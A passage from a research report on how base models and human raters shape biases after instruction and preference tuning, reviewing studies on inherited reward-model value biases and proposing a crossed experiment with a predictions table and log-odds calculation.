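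Models that shared a base model had more similar lists. The average distance between two lists was 1.18 within a base model and 1.33 across base models, a difference of 0.14. When the models were grouped by instruction data instead, the averages were 1.24 within groups and 1.28 across them, a difference of about 0.05. A standard measure of how cleanly groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.10 for base models, 0.03 for instruction data and 0.01 for random groups. By distance, the base model mattered about three times as much as the instruction data, but even the base-model groups overlapped heavily. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two datasets.

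This is good evidence that a base model influences which biases appear after tuning, but weaker evidence for sharpening. On valid arguments, OLMo's belief-bias score went from 0.04 to −0.32 after its original tuning, while T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. Most of the retuned models kept the direction of their base model's family, whichever dataset they were tuned on. But neither base model's score differed significantly from zero, and each had the opposite sign to the score after tuning. The base models seem to have determined how tuning would affect them without showing the bias in their own top answers. Itzhak and colleagues call this disposition a latent bias but do not identify what it consists of.

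The experiment's main limitation for the dispute about raters is that it swapped instruction data, not preference labels. Nobody compared two answers at any stage, and the training included no reward or KL penalty. Preference labels might shift biases much more or much less than instructions do.

### Giving two reward models the same ratings

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models, rather than finished assistants, from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same preference ratings and training settings for both. They then compared how the reward models scored words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "love", as one-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?"

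The Llama reward models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma ones, which ranked relationship words higher. With about 77,000 rated pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. With about 100,000 pairs from another collection, it mostly disappeared, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

The ratings cannot explain the gap, because they were identical. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma models gave to these words, both before and after tuning. A reward can therefore favour words that are likely under a base model even if no rater favoured them. If developers build the assistant and its reward model on the same base model, the result could look exactly like a typicality preference. With different base models, the reward would pull the assistant towards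 words that are likely under the reward model's base.

The experiment covers two groups of words in one-word answers. It does not show that reward rises with log-likelihood in general, which exact sharpening would require.

### A crossed experiment

To separate the accounts, researchers would need to vary the base model and the raters together. They could choose two base models whose likely answers to the same prompts differ, and two groups of raters who differ in how strongly they prefer typical text. They would then train each base model on each group's ratings, giving four combinations. Every rater would judge the same pairs of equally good answers, and each base model would also serve as the reference model.

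The prompts should include some on which neither base model shows a bias, such as a framing question that both answer the same way under either wording. The accounts make these predictions:

| Cause of the change | Order of equally good answers | A bias absent from the base model | Raters with a stronger typicality preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening without raters | Each model keeps its own | Stays absent | No effect |
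| Typicality preference, where the model agrees with raters about what is familiar | Stays the same | Stays absent | More sharpening |
| Typicality preference, where the model disagrees with them | May flatten or reverse | May appear | Larger shift towards the raters' familiar answers |
| Another bias that raters share | May reverse in either model | May appear in both | No effect, unless the groups also differ in that bias |

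This report proposes a simple calculation that could help interpret the results. Suppose that one base model favours joke A over joke D and the other favours D over A by the same amount. After tuning on the same ratings, the log-odds of A over D rise by 1.0 in the first model and fall by 0.6 in the second. The average change, +0.2, is the shift towards A that both models share. Half the difference, 0.8, is how far each model moved towards the joke it already favoured, apart from that shared shift.

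In ideal preference optimization with a single reward model, the change in log-odds equals the difference in reward divided by β, which is the same for both base models. Identical ratings can therefore explain the shared shift but not the 0.8. That part would have to come from reward models that inherited different preferences, as in the Llama and Gemma experiment, or from training that did not reach the ideal solution. If that part were large and stayed the same when the raters changed, it would be strong evidence for sharpening without raters. If almost all of the change were shared and grew with the raters' typicality preference, the raters would be the better explanation.

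Finding suitable raters may be the hardest step. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people who rate under time pressure may rely on heuristics or superficial features, so hurrying one group might strengthen its preference for familiar text, but it might also strengthen other biases, such as a preference for longer text. The researchers would need to know only how much α differs between the groups, not its true value in either. They would also need several seeds for each combination, given how much bias scores vary by chance.

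### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have run this experiment. The nearest is *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which combined two models, two preference datasets and two training methods. It had the models choose what to say about, for example, a friend's cake that deserved one star out of five, and used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind.

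Both models gave more weight to information after training on UltraFeedback than after training on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments that emphasises harmlessness. But Qwen gave it more weight than Llama on both datasets, and the two models did not converge. Sharpening predicts that each model moves towards its own likely answers, but Murthy and colleagues did not measure this.

The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the shared shift need not come from the raters. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the same reward model scored the answers for every dataset. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, and they were instruction-tuned again on the preferred answers before preference optimization.

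Other researchers have changed the raters more directly. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) describes separate DPO models for different demographic groups of raters, across seven models. The evaluation measured toxicity and emotional awareness using only each model's most likely answer to each prompt, so it could not detect a loss of variety.

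*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares training on everyone in PRISM with training on subsets chosen to be more representative. PRISM participants rated answers in their own conversations, so changing the raters also changes the prompts. Neither project appears to have measured how strongly its raters preferred typical text. Researchers could do this for PRISM without new ratings by calculating each answer's log-likelihood under a base model and comparing the preference between groups.
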